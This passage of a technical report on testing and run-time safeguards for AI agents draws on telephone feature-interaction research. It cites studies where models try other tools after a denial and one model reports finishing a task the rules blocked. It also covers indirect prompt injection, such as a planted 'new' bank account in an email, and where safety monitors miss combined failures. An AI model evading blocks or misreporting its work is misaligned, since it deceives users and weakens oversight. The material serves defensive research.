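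This favors small arrays, but average scores can hide rare failures, such as a combination that leaks a medical record in 1% of runs. Ming Liu also found components that lowered the score in one configuration and raised it in another, and a possible three-way interaction whose size was very uncertain. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) reports a more extreme example from a test of 192 configurations. In one family of tasks, the interaction between two settings was about 98 percentage points under one controller and zero under five others. If the choice of controller counts as a setting, that is a three-way interaction, like the 18 failures that Zhang and colleagues found only with three updates.

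### How many runs each configuration needs

A covering array tells a developer which configurations to run, but one safe run of each is weak evidence when failures are random. If an agent fails in a fraction p of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the developer needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For a failure that occurs in 1% of runs, n is 299. The table gives the number of runs for other rates.

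| Failure rate | Runs per configuration | Five configurations | All sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 145 | 464 |
| 5% | 59 | 295 | 944 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,495 | 4,784 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 14,975 | 47,920 |

The array saves more than two-thirds of the runs, but testing is still expensive. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that a complex run with a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 1,495 runs would cost between about $7,500 and $22,400.

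If all 1,495 runs are safe, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% in every one of the five configurations. The claim needs no correction for testing five at once, because it is wrong only if a configuration with a failure rate of 1% or more produced no failures. The developer can also claim that the average rate across the five is below about 0.2%. The two claims are consistent, since the average would be 0.2% if one configuration failed in 1% of runs and the other four never failed.

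The result doesn't directly cover the other 11 configurations. To extend it to them, the developer has to assume that any dangerous pair causes failures whatever else is switched on, which could be false. For example, a planner that refuses many requests might hide an interaction between the memory and the email tool until somebody switches the planner off. In the five-row array, the memory and the email tool are on together only in B and D, and both also include another component.

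The claim also depends on how the developer chose the runs. Repeating one request 299 times gives a failure rate for that request. To estimate the rate for the agent's ordinary work, the developer has to sample requests from that work, and even then the estimate is a poor guide to how the agent will handle an attacker who keeps trying new wordings. The notes in the agent's memory have to vary too, because 299 runs with the same note test only that note.

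Sequential testing can reduce the number of runs needed. The tester evaluates the evidence after each run and stops once it is strong enough, instead of fixing the number of runs in advance. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this reduced the number of trials by 78%. It saves much less when an agent never fails and the developer wants to show that its failure rate is below 1%. An agent that fails 1% of the time still has a 13% chance of completing 200 runs safely, and it takes about 299 safe runs to bring that chance down to 5%.

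### An audit of agent safety tests

Published safety benchmarks usually contain a fixed set of cases, and an agent can pass them all while failing on cases they omit. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeAudit, a method that looks for such omissions, and applies it to three benchmarks in four environments each, such as email, travel and finance.

SafeAudit generates new tests in two stages. First, a language model receives a description of the available tools and lists sequences of tool calls that a real user might trigger, along with ways each could go wrong. For example, a search may return several matches, and the agent may silently pick one. The model then turns each sequence into concrete requests from people in different jobs, some of whom tell the agent not to ask for confirmation. The main experiment used 25 kinds of workflow with 20 cases each,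 for a total of 500 tests per environment.

To decide which tests go beyond a benchmark, Chen and colleagues convert the benchmark into rules:

1. For each benchmark case, a language model writes a "must" or "must not" rule that would prevent the unsafe behavior.
2. An algorithm picks a small set of rules that together cover the benchmark, and people remove duplicates.
3. The researchers add the rules to the agent's prompt one at a time, and drop each new test once the agent handles it safely.
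4. The tests that still end in unsafe behavior after the last rule count as uncovered.

The uncovered rate is the number of these tests divided by the number generated. The table shows its range across the four environments of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 52–70% | 52–63% | 11–28% |
| AgentHarm | 13–19% | 6–10% | 12–20% |
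| ToolSafety | 42–78% | 6–30% | 10–35% |

Chen and colleagues summarize the 36 results as showing that more than 20% of unsafe patterns were left uncovered. The average is about 31%, but 17 of the results are below 20%, including all 12 for AgentHarm. SafeAudit had a higher uncovered rate than two simpler ways of generating tests in 31 of the 36 comparisons.

In one uncovered failure, the user asked the agent to reply to an invoice and use the payment link from the same email. The agent replied to the right message but took the link from a different thread, which was forwarded and possibly malicious. Each tool call was plausible, but the agent passed the wrong data from one to the next.

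The uncovered rate depends on the agent and the judge as well as on gaps in the benchmark. An agent can fail because it ignores an adequate rule. In the same five environments of Agent-SafetyBench, the rate was 7 to 13% for GPT-5 and 28 to 46% for Qwen3-32B. For GPT-4o-mini in the email environment, replacing the judge lowered the rate from 56% to 46%. Random variation may also lower the rate, because a test that the agent passes once drops out permanently, even if the agent would fail it on the next attempt.

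The uncovered rate rose as SafeAudit generated more tests, then leveled off. A level rate means that new tests still go uncovered as often as before, so it doesn't show that the list of unsafe patterns is nearly complete. Chen and colleagues interpret the leveling as gradually approaching broader coverage, though they acknowledge that absolute completeness is impossible.

SafeAudit varies the request and the sequence of tool calls but not the harness, so it can't show the effect of a different planner or memory. The closest published work to a covering array for an agent's own parts, *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), is still a plan. It proposes testing 16 of the 32 combinations of five additions to a coding harness: a permission gate, subagents, a planning mode, a to-do list and a method for shortening the context. In a design of this kind, every on/off combination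 of any four additions appears exactly once. Six configurations would cover the pairs, but 16 let the researchers estimate the size of each pair's interaction, provided interactions among three or more parts are small.

### Choosing what to vary

A factor is anything the developer varies on purpose, such as the prompt, the memory contents, the tools, the planner or the model version. Each factor needs a few settings that differ in ways that could plausibly affect safety. "On" and "off" are too crude for memory, because an empty memory and one that contains "you don't need to keep asking me" can lead to very different behavior.

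Changing one factor should leave the others as they were. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) does this with eight configurations made from three factors. One factor adds pressure to reach a goal without changing what the agent is allowed to do. Another replaces the earlier conversation with a summary that omits the prohibitions but leaves the tools unchanged. The third makes a forbidden action technically possible without making it necessary. If the added pressure had also included a new permission, nobody could tell which of the two had caused a violation.

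With two or three settings for each of five factors, an agent might have 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 configurations. These nine contain every pair of settings:

| Memory | Planner | Prompt | Tools | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | None | Check authorization | Read only | Current |
| Empty | Gives goals | Neutral | Read and send | New |
| Empty | Gives detailed steps | Neutral | Read and send | Current |
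| Ordinary notes | None | Neutral | Read and send | New |
| Ordinary notes | Gives goals | Neutral | Read only | Current |
| Ordinary notes | Gives detailed steps | Check authorization | Read and send | New |
| "No need to ask" | None | Neutral | Read and send | Current |
| "No need to ask" | Gives goals | Check authorization | Read and send | Current |
| "No need to ask" | Gives detailed steps | Neutral | Read only | New |

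At 299 runs each, the nine configurations need 2,691 runs instead of 21,528. The array omits what may be the most worrying combination: an agent with a "no need to ask" note, a planner that gives detailed steps, and tools that can send data. A developer who suspects a particular combination should add it by hand. Formal analysis could help find others by showing which tools can pass data to each other.

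The developer also needs a way to judge each run, such as a log check for forbidden tool calls. A model's published safety claims provide only some of the criteria. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) examined 56 claims from selected sections of system cards and found that outsiders could test 29 of them by sending prompts. Most of the others concerned internal behavior or the developer's own evaluations.

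### Impossible combinations

Some settings can't occur together. If the four-component agent stores its notes in files, its memory can't work without the file tool, so configuration D is impossible. Deleting D would remove the only tests of two possible pairs: the planner without the file tool, and the email tool without the file tool. Replacing D with 1001, in which only the planner and the email tool are on, restores both. The array still has five rows and now covers every pair of settings that can occur together.

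Serra and colleagues explain that finding the smallest array becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, so no known method is fast for every large case. This should seldom matter for an agent with five or ten factors, because a program can find a good array quickly and a few extra rows do little harm.

Tests should include combinations that are against the rules but still possible. For example, a company might forbid agents with access to patient records from using the email tool, but an administrator could still enable both. The developer should try that configuration and check that the harness blocks it.

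### What to rerun after a change

When a developer changes one component, the old results remain valid for configurations that don't contain it. After a change to the planner in the four-component agent, the developer can keep the results for A and B but has to rerun C, E, and either D or its replacement. The planner is on in all three, and each other component is on in at least one of them and off in at least one. At 299 runs each, the three configurations take 897 runs.

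Adding a fifth component takes even less work. The five old configurations already cover its "off" setting. The developer can cover every pair that involves its "on" setting by testing two new configurations, one with only the new component on and one with everything on, which takes 598 runs. Both new configurations are still possible if memory depends on the file tool. If only the configuration with everything on fails, the developer will need more tests to find out why.

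The model is part of every configuration, so a new model version makes all the old results out of date. In Ming Liu's experiments, adding reflection to an agent with tools lowered its score with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model but raised it by the same amount with the 70-billion-parameter one. A combination that was safe with the old model could likewise be unsafe with the new one. A company that rents a model from a provider may not know that the model has changed, so it should request a fixed version where possible and repeat a few tests on a schedule.

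Bhardwaj's method for retesting has three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. It reports a regression only when the success rate has fallen by more than a chosen margin, and it requires more runs when the evidence is unclear. Detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario. That would be enough to notice that a support agent had started sending many customers to the wrong department, but it is far too few to test for leaks of patient records, since 100 runs without a leak are compatible with a leak rate of almost 3%.

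After some changes, developers can reuse recorded runs instead of making new ones. If a developer changes only the program that checks finished runs for violations, they can run the new version on the old recordings without running the model again. A new planner, however, would give the model different instructions, so measuring its effect on refusals requires new runs.

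## Can conflicts be caught and settled while the agent runs?

Tests cover only the combinations that a developer tried before release. A run-time method monitors whatever combination is running and intervenes when its parts conflict. In telephone research, a feature manager often did this. It was a program between the features and the rest of the exchange that observed their messages and decided which feature could act. It had to settle conflicts as well as find them, because nobody can redesign a feature during a call.

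### What a feature manager needs to know

The simplest managers looked up conflicts in a table. In one early design that Calder and colleagues describe, the manager checked the status of one feature before letting a subscriber use another. *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989), a Bell Labs paper, gives a rule that such a table could hold. A caller can't use automatic callback on a busy line that has call waiting, unless another call is already waiting there. A full table needs an entry for every pair of features, or 45 entries for 10 features and 4,950 for 100. Someone also has to know how both features in each pair work.

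Other managers consulted recordings during live calls. Engineers ran each feature alone in a closed test environment and stored a "signature" of its behavior. This method needs one signature per feature instead of one per pair. It also works for old software without reliable documentation, because engineers can record the whole system as a single feature. Reiff-Marganiec (2002), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems*, objects that an isolated environment isn't always practical. Such an environment also can't include the features of distant subscribers who may later join the call.

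A third kind of manager had no advance information and relied only on the messages it observed during a call. Calder and colleagues considered this kind the most flexible and probably the hardest to develop, and they knew of very few examples.

### Trying each response and rolling back

The main example of settling conflicts at run time borrowed an idea from databases, where a program can make changes provisionally and then commit or undo them. *An Infrastructure for Feature Interaction Resolution in a Multiple Service Environment* (Marples, Magill and Smith, 1995) let features propose responses to an event, which a manager could accept or reject. *The Use of Rollback to Prevent Incorrect Operation of Features* (Marples and Magill, 1998) developed the approach further. Each feature runs inside a wrapper called a cocoon, so nobody has to change the feature itself.

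Suppose a subscriber has both call waiting and forwarding on busy, and a second call arrives. The method works as follows:

1. The manager tells each cocoon to start a transaction, and the cocoon copies its feature so that it can return to the current state.
2. The manager sends the event to every feature and collects the responses.
3. Call waiting responds with a tone for the subscriber, and forwarding responds with a new destination. Two features have answered one event, so the manager reports an interaction.
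4. The manager sends the first response to the copies of the features, in case it triggers others, and continues until no more responses arrive. This produces one possible course for the call.
5. The manager rolls the features back to their earlier state and tries the second response in the same way.
6. The manager commits one of the possible courses by sending its messages to the telephones.

Calder and colleagues describe the final choice as simple precedence, where the higher-ranked feature wins. Reiff-Marganiec also describes a version in which a human operator picks a course of action, and a database reuses that choice when the conflict recurs. His own extension automates the choice. It removes duplicates and courses of action that break general rules, then prefers those that satisfy the most features or have higher priority.

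The method detects conflicts in which two features respond to the same event, or one feature's response triggers the other. It doesn't address cases in which one feature hides an event from another. For example, Bob's forwarding hides the event from Carol's blocking, so the blocking isn't triggered and the manager detects no conflict.

The same would happen with a planner that removes the warning signs from a request. If the model that receives the subtask doesn't refuse, the manager has no conflict to settle. If the model does refuse, the manager can apply a simple precedence rule that a refusal always outranks a tool call, but only if the harness doesn't record the refusal as an error.

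### Features that negotiate

Precedence can satisfy one feature fully and the other not at all. Some researchers tried negotiation instead. A program representing each feature exchanged proposals and counterproposals with the others, either directly or through a negotiator that suggested solutions from experience, until all of them accepted one. In a third version, an arbitrator made the decision alone. Another design used a "blackboard", a shared data area where the programs posted their intended actions and amended each other's entries. The company Mitel used a blackboard in its MediaPath product.

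In telephone networks, a feature could detect another only by its effect on a call, and the signaling between parts of the network couldn't carry proposals. Negotiation between features therefore required new components and often a new network architecture. Reiff-Marganiec ruled it out for existing exchanges because their software was too large, fragile and poorly documented to rebuild.

The parts of an agent already exchange text, so negotiation would be easy to add. It could work well for a conflict between two preferences, such as keeping a meeting short and making it thorough. Negotiating over refusals looks risky, because a planner could argue a model out of refusing, perhaps just by claiming that someone has already approved the request.

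### One rule for each shared variable

Cars have a similar problem. Cruise control may try to speed a car up to the driver's chosen speed while speed-limit control tries to slow it down, and both do so by setting the car's acceleration. Bocovich and Atlee (2014), in *Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions*, give each shared variable its own resolver. The resolver collects all the values that features request for that variable and computes the result by a fixed rule:

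| Variable | Rule when requests conflict |
|---|---|
| Acceleration | The driver's requests come first, then those of safety features, then all others. Within a group, the lowest value wins. |
| Steering | The driver's requests come first. Within a group, the resolver takes the average. |
| Warning light | The light shows each requested value in turn. |

Six resolvers were enough for 24 features, which form 276 pairs. A new feature needs no new rule if it sets a variable that already has one. Bocovich and Atlee prove that the resolvers never produce conflicting actions. If the developer's rules also meet certain conditions, each resolver produces exactly one outcome and leaves a lone request unchanged. The proofs don't show that the outcome is right for the driver. The case study tested whether developers could express such rules and didn't test how safely the car would drive.

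Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, object to methods that pick a winner when both features matter. Their example is a drone carrying a donated organ. One feature flies it to the hospital on time, and another lands it when the battery is low. If turbulence drains the battery, landing may save the drone but lose the organ. In the notation of the φ1 and φ2 test, the two features together can't satisfy φ1 ∧ φ2. The method looks for slightly weaker properties that they can satisfy:

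F1 + F2 ⊨ φ1′ ∧ φ2′

For instance, the drone might land when its battery falls below 5% instead of 10%. The operator sets a limit on how far each property may weaken, and a solver searches for the smallest total change within those limits.

In simulations of 25 delivery scenarios, this method satisfied the two requirements better overall than a fixed priority did. But both methods had negative average scores, meaning they usually fell short of the original requirements. When the solver finds no compromise within the limits, the system picks one of the conflicting actions.

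Some arguments of an agent's tool calls could have resolvers too. If two parts of the harness set different spending limits, the lower one could apply. If they have different lists of who may receive a document, only people on both lists could get it. Such rules would also cover tools that the developer has never seen, provided the harness can tell which argument holds the amount or the recipient. They wouldn't help with the wording of an email, since text has no minimum or average. Partly allowing a refused action often doesn't work either, because sending half of a patient's record to the wrong person is still a leak.

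### When nobody knows all the features

For decades, one company usually built both the exchange and most of its features. The features were few enough that experienced designers could find the conflicts themselves. Deregulation threatened this arrangement. Tsang and Magill (1998), in *The network operator's perspective*, expected regulators in many countries to make the established operators open their networks to other providers.

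Competing providers keep the details of their products private, so an operator might first encounter a feature when a call used it. Calder and colleagues expected that it would become impossible even to know which features existed. They thought conflicts between features from different providers could only be handled by run-time methods that need no detailed knowledge of the features, which rules out tables of known conflicts.

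This was a good argument, but companies rarely acted on it. Calder and colleagues found only two apparent industrial uses of run-time methods, and conference papers on them were becoming rarer. They speculated that engineers could still handle most conflicts during design, and that the changes to the network had been too expensive.

An agent that loads tools from many vendors faces the situation that feature interaction researchers predicted for the telephone network. Each vendor can test its own tool but not the tools that other vendors will release next month. The harness also gets little information about a tool when loading it. Cartagena and Teixeira point out that tool definitions usually include a name, a description and a list of parameters, but not whether an action can be undone or exposes personal data.

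Marples and Magill's method needed a single point through which all messages passed. A company's private exchange had one, but the public telephone network didn't. Most agents have one too, because every tool call passes through the harness, where a monitor can inspect and block it. But when the agent hands part of a task to an agent run by another company, the monitor can't inspect or block the second agent's tool calls.

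### A monitor that follows an interaction graph

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a monitor for the failures they had found, in which an agent was safe with either of two harness updates alone but not with both. Checking every combination in advance soon takes a lot of work. With ten memory entries, ten prompts or skills, and ten tools, there are 1,300 ways to combine items from two or all three of these groups. One more tool adds another 120.

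The monitor instead keeps a graph of the combinations that seem worth checking. Each node is one version of a prompt, skill, memory entry or tool. The graph is a hypergraph, which means one connection can join three or more nodes, so it can represent a failure that needs three updates even if every pair among them is safe. In the bank example, one connection would join the prompt that authorizes a person to the memory entry that contains the account.

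When the harness changes, the monitor updates only the part of the graph near the change:

1. It finds existing nodes related to the new one, using records of where the update came from, and collects everything within three steps of them.
2. It proposes connections between the new node and these neighbors, based on patterns already in the graph.
3. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, discards the connections that seem implausible.
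4. The rest enter the graph as predicted. A connection becomes observed once a run confirms that its parts really do act together.

While the agent works, the monitor keeps a set A of the nodes active in the current decision. When a node becomes active, the monitor checks only the connections that include it. If every node of a connection e is active (e ⊆ A), the monitor runs a safety check before the agent's action takes effect and blocks the action if the check fails.

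Zhang and colleagues compared the monitor with three alternatives. The first checks every action. The second, SHE, retests the whole harness after each update. The third, HarnessLens, tests only the behavior that an update is likely to affect. The table shows the results for the 157 eligible panels on AgentDojo.

| Method | Joint failures | Tasks completed | Actions checked during runs | Added time per task |
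|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 22 (14.01%) | Not reported | None | None |
| Check every action | 1 (0.64%) | 58.6% | 100% | 103.9 s |
| SHE | 6 (3.82%) | 57.3% | None | 77.1 s |
| HarnessLens | 8 (5.10%) | 52.9% | None | 33.8 s |
| Interaction graph | 2 (1.27%) | 59.2% | 33.6% | 32.5 s |

The graph monitor prevented almost as many failures as checking every action and added less than a third as much time. It needed 82 test runs per update, compared with 1,200 for SHE. On Agent Security Bench, it reduced joint failures from 19 to 1 in 1,243 panels while checking 24.6% of actions. Widening the search neighborhood from three steps to four didn't help. The monitor still missed two failures on AgentDojo, and it checked 47.6% of actions.

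Two failures in 157 panels are consistent with a true failure rate of about 0.2% to 4.5%, so the monitor's advantage over SHE could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues say the monitor preserves the agent's usefulness, but they don't report how many tasks the agent completed with both updates and no safeguard, so the table shows only that the monitor did about as well as the alternatives.

A bigger limitation is that the safety check used the benchmark's own definition of a violation, which Zhang and colleagues also used to score the results. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the graph triggers a check at the right moment. A company running an agent has no such definition to rely on, so its checks would make more mistakes.

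The monitor also checks only the interactions in its graph. If the search doesn't find a combination, or the small model discards it, the agent can act on it unchecked. Every connection must include at least two kinds of component, so the graph would miss a leak between two tools through a shared folder unless a prompt, skill or memory entry was also involved. Even then, the monitor starts a new set A for each decision, so it could miss harm that builds up over several decisions.

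### Blocking forbidden calls

In the GAP experiments, Cartagena and Teixeira tested a simpler safeguard, a fixed list of rules that software applies to each tool call. Where the software enforced these rules, it blocked forbidden calls, notified the model of each denial, and removed personal data from the results of other calls.

Enforcement reduced leaks in all six models. A run counted as a leak if the model attempted a forbidden call and its reply contained planted personal data. Under the neutral prompt, the drop in the share of such runs ranged from 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31 for GLM-4.7. Enforcement also blocked the calls in the run where Claude requested four production passwords and relied on the access controls to allow or block the requests.

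But the published averages imply that GLM still leaked data in roughly a third of its runs with the rules enforced, presumably because some data reached the model in ways the rules didn't cover.

Enforcement did not detectably reduce attempts at forbidden calls. The largest change in any model was 4.5 percentage points, but the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 10 to 13 points or more. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that enforcement works as a "catch layer" and does not change how models behave.

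The design made any other result unlikely, because the models learned of the rules only when a call was denied, and by then the run already counted as an attempt. To test for deterrence, researchers could describe the rules in advance or count further attempts after the first denial. Advance warnings do seem to help, since the prompt about authorization reduced forbidden calls in every model.

Rules that check one call at a time can't detect harm that comes from a sequence of calls. Cartagena and Teixeira give the example of an agent that queries a list of patients and then a medication database. Neither query is forbidden, but together they reveal who takes which drug. They cite an earlier study in which attacks built from individually harmless calls succeeded more than 90% of the time. To detect this kind of harm, a monitor would have to record what the agent has read, possibly including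 what it read in earlier sessions.

The rules can also block legitimate work. They flagged 3.8% of the runs in which the user had asked only for permitted data. The rate was 14.2% for DeepSeek and 0% for Claude. Some of these flags were justified. For instance, after finding the one setting it was asked to check, DeepSeek requested the entire configuration, which contained secrets.

### The cost of stopping

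A run-time method needs a default for conflicts it can't settle. Many telephone methods defaulted to ending the call. Calder and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that "a single call is very cheap", so the users are at most annoyed and can dial again. A cleverer solution might take too long to compute and still confuse them.

Stopping an agent can have much worse consequences. For example, an agent moving a patient's appointment to another clinic might cancel the old appointment, and then a monitor might block the message that would book the new one because it includes a diagnosis. The block may be correct, but it leaves the patient with no appointment. If the monitor had stopped the agent before the cancellation, the patient would still have the old one.

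Marples and Magill's method avoids this problem by trying every alternative before anything reaches the telephones. It assumes that a feature has no side effects while the manager tries it out, apart from changes to a few known variables that the manager can reset. Only part of what an agent does meets this condition. The harness can easily save and restore the text that the model has read, and it can try out edits on a copy of a file. But it can't try out an email to a clinic, because the next step depends on the clinic's reply, and it can't take the email back once the clinic has read it.

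For actions like these, the harness could hold the call until the monitor has checked both the call and, where possible, the steps that must follow it. In the appointment example, it could book the new appointment first and cancel the old one only after the clinic confirms the new one. This requires knowing which actions are irreversible, but tool definitions usually don't include that information. Until they do, a cautious harness would have to treat an unfamiliar tool as irreversible and ask the user before running it. A user who tires of these frequent interruptions may tell the agent to stop asking, and an agent with memory could apply that instruction too broadly.

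Blocking one call and letting the agent continue is less disruptive than ending the whole run, but the agent may try to get around the block. Cartagena and Teixeira saw some models stop after a denial and others try different tools. In extreme cases, a model reported completing a task that the rules had blocked, and a patient who received such a report would have no reason to call the clinic.

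## Can the architecture rule out bad combinations?

An architecture can prevent some conflicts that a monitor would have to settle as they come up. It does this by fixing the order in which features act and limiting what each one can read or change. These constraints also apply to features that haven't been written yet.

### Features as boxes in a chain

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave conceived Distributed Feature Composition (DFC) in 1996 and published it in 1998 as an architecture for telephone services. Each feature is a separate program, or box, and a call passes through a chain of boxes on its way to the other person's phone. A box can end the call, play an announcement or change the destination, without any information about which boxes come before or after it. When it has nothing to do, it passes every signal on unchanged, so the rest of the chain works as if it weren't there.

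A router builds the chain as the call proceeds. It chooses the next box based on the two addresses, the features each person subscribes to, a preset order of precedence, and the history of the call, which travels with the setup signal. Engineers can therefore change the order without editing any box.

The order can decide what happens to a call. Bredereke (2002), in *Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements*, describes a line with both call forwarding and screening of outgoing calls. A teenager forwards the family's line to a number that the parents have blocked, then dials the family's own number. If screening acts first:

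1. Screening checks the family's number, which isn't on the list, and lets the call pass.
2. Forwarding replaces it with the blocked number, and the blocked phone rings.

If forwarding acts first:

1. Forwarding replaces the family's number with the blocked one.
2. Screening finds that number on the list and ends the call.

The second order fails when parents who have blocked all long-distance calls visit a friend in a neighboring town and forward their calls there.

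| Call | Screening first | Forwarding first |
|---|---|---|
| The teenager dials home to reach a blocked number | Goes through, wrongly | Blocked, rightly |
| Someone calls the parents, who are at the friend's house | Goes through, rightly | Blocked, wrongly |

Neither order handles both calls. Bredereke traces the problem to forwarding, which changes what "the person called" means, while screening still relies on the old meaning.

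Ordering the boxes would not have helped Carol either, whose call blocking treated Alice's call as Bob's. The call reaches Carol only through Bob, so his boxes always come before hers. DFC therefore also restricts how a box may change the setup signal. In *Ordering Features by Category*, Zimmer and Atlee (2012) report that Zave proved that her conventions for translating addresses guarantee, among other things, that users are who they appear to be.

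Finding a good order is hard because n features have n! possible orders, or about 3.6 million for ten features. Zimmer and Atlee sorted 352 telephone features into 14 categories and wrote a program to search for the best order of the categories. An acceptable order had to satisfy four hard principles, such as verifying people's identity before they can use their features, and break as few of six soft ones as possible. For example, a feature that records missed callers has to come before one that rejects all calls, or it won't record the callers. Human experts still had to order the features within each category.

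AT&T used DFC commercially. According to the project history *Distributed Feature Composition*, the team delivered 11 advanced features for a trial of CallVantage, an internet telephone service, within two months of starting. CallVantage later served 100,000 customers, and the team later built AT&T's internal teleconferencing service. In *Experience with Component-Based Development of a Telecommunication Service*, Bond, Cheung and colleagues report that a typical call between two subscribers passed through about 20 boxes and that the feature code had very few bugs. They also struggled with the software's speed, and they describe DFC as "a radical and unpopular technology" within the industry. These are the developers' own accounts, and nobody built the same features another way for comparison.

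### A priority rule for busy lines

The plus sign in Zave's B + F1 + F2 is a composition operator. A chain with a fixed order is one such operator, and her priority rule for busy treatments (the features that handle a busy line) is another. Under that rule, only the highest-priority treatment whose condition E holds may act.

Suppose a line has three treatments. Voice mail accepts any caller and has the lowest priority. Forwarding to an assistant applies during office hours and has the middle priority. A tone that interrupts the current call applies to family members and has the highest. Voice mail then acts only when

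E1 ∧ ¬E2 ∧ ¬E3

No engineer writes this condition into voice mail, and its description still contains only E1. When the subscriber's daughter calls at ten in the morning, all three conditions hold and she gets the interrupting tone. If the company introduces a fourth treatment with a higher priority, the operator adds ¬E4, and nobody has to edit the first three treatments.

This works because the treatments all have the same form and one of them is enough for any call. The operator also has to know about every relevant treatment. In another of Zave's examples, a sales group forwards a customer's call to Bob, whose cellphone is off, and Bob's voice mail answers. Voice mail is reasonable for Bob's own calls, but a rule that covers only Bob's features can't return the customer's call to the group's feature, which would serve the customer better because it could find another salesperson.

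### What no order can settle

Some telephone subscribers pay to see who is calling, and others pay to hide their number. When a caller with a hidden number reaches someone who pays to see it, any order of the two features denies one of them what they want. Bredereke reports that even TINA, an entirely new architecture from a worldwide consortium of telephone companies and suppliers, had no mechanism for such conflicts. Zimmer and Atlee left out interactions between a caller's features and the recipient's, because most of them have no agreed correct behavior. Once people have decided whose wish should prevail, the architecture can enforce the decision.

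Features can also affect each other through something the router doesn't control. Zave describes a conference server that calls Alice at an address with a "find me" feature. While that feature looks for her, it plays a message asking the caller to wait. The server mistakes the message for a person answering, asks for a PIN, gets none and hangs up before Alice can pick up. The features are chained in the right order, but they interact through the sound on the line. *About Feature Interaction* lists a method by Zave that eliminates some of these audio interactions, while others remain future work. An agent's tools can interact similarly through a shared folder.

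### Where to place an agent's safety decision

Order matters in an agent for the same reason it mattered on the family's telephone line. A safety check has access to the user's own words if it runs before the planner, but the tool calls don't exist yet. Running it after the planner gives it the exact call, but perhaps only the planner's version of the request. A possible remedy, based on DFC's setup signal, is to send the original request with every subtask, as the router sends the history with the call.

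Two checks that can only veto an action are easier to combine than screening and forwarding. If M means that the model is willing to make a call and B means that the software at the tool boundary permits it, the harness can use the operator

allowed = M ∧ B

The result is the same in either order, provided neither check changes what the other reads.

Relying on M alone leaves the agent exposed when the model makes a mistake. The usual test is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. *Trident* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no other protection, resisted all 909 attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, while 34.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1. On a harder benchmark, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of Sonnet's runs and 68.1% of GPT-4.1's. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers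 will always get past defenses that depend on a model to separate instructions from data.

Relying on B alone fails in a different way, because most designs of this type assume that the user is trustworthy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption and excludes users' attempts to talk a model out of its training. The man looking for his former partner is the user, so his request would count as trusted, and a boundary that permits address searches would let it through.

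Using both checks covers more cases, though a model may leave the decision to the boundary, as Claude did when it requested production passwords.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares prompt injection to a problem that operating systems face. Computers keep programs and data in the same memory, so operating systems mark some areas as data that the processor must never run. A language model reads instructions and data as one stream of text. No widely adopted method separates them inside the model, but several recent designs separate them outside it.

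CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, uses two models. One writes a program from the user's request before it reads any outside data. The other reads that data in isolation and extracts values for the program, such as a date or an address. CaMeL then checks each tool call against rules. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives a simplified example, in which the agent may create a calendar event only if all the attendees are trusted.

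FIDES, a Microsoft design from the same year, attaches labels to data and carries them forward. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document and Ben, Chloe and Dan may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both:

readers(summary) = readers(first) ∩ readers(second)

The planner receives placeholders instead of untrusted text. It can open a placeholder, but its context then counts as untrusted, and the rules restrict what it may do afterward.

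*Trident* limits which capabilities may coexist in one model. The model that plans never reads untrusted text, the model that reads it has no tools, and a third model writes the rules without seeing either the text or the plan. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to take care of a caterer's email and pay from the team account:

1. Before anyone opens the email, the third model writes rules for this task. They allow one payment to a vendor on file, a reply to the user's manager and a reply to one vendor contact.
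2. The reading model fills in a form about the email. Each answer that the planner may see comes from a fixed list, such as yes or no, or one of three vendors.
3. The harness looks up the vendor's account in the company's own records and allows one payment to it, up to $5,000.
4. If the email contains a line giving a "new" bank account, and the planner tries to pay it, the harness refuses because the account number came from untrusted text.

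Trident also counts the information that reaches the planner this way. If the planner receives b bits of information from untrusted data, including signals such as failed calls, an attacker can choose among at most 2ᵇ courses of action. The proof is sound, but the bound is loose at realistic sizes. The median run on the harder benchmark used 19 to 26 bits for answers alone, and 24 bits allow almost 17 million courses of action. The protection measured in the tests came from hiding the text, from the rules and from the user's review.

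Isolation could itself interact with refusals. An email may contain the one detail that would lead a model to refuse, but a planner that receives only form answers may never receive that detail. The published results for these designs cover successful attacks and completed tasks, so they don't show whether refusals become rarer.

### How many tasks the separation costs

The table shows results from *Trident* with GPT-4.1. On ReplanInject, the harder benchmark, the agent usually can't settle its plan until it has read the text that contains the attack. In the last two rows, the user approves every request, which is the worst case for safety.

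| Design | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | ReplanInject tasks completed under attack | ReplanInject attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 82.5% | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| FIDES | 25.8% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| FIDES with approvals | 50.5% | 36.6% | 6.5% |
| Trident with approvals | 68.0% | 54.2% | 4.1% |

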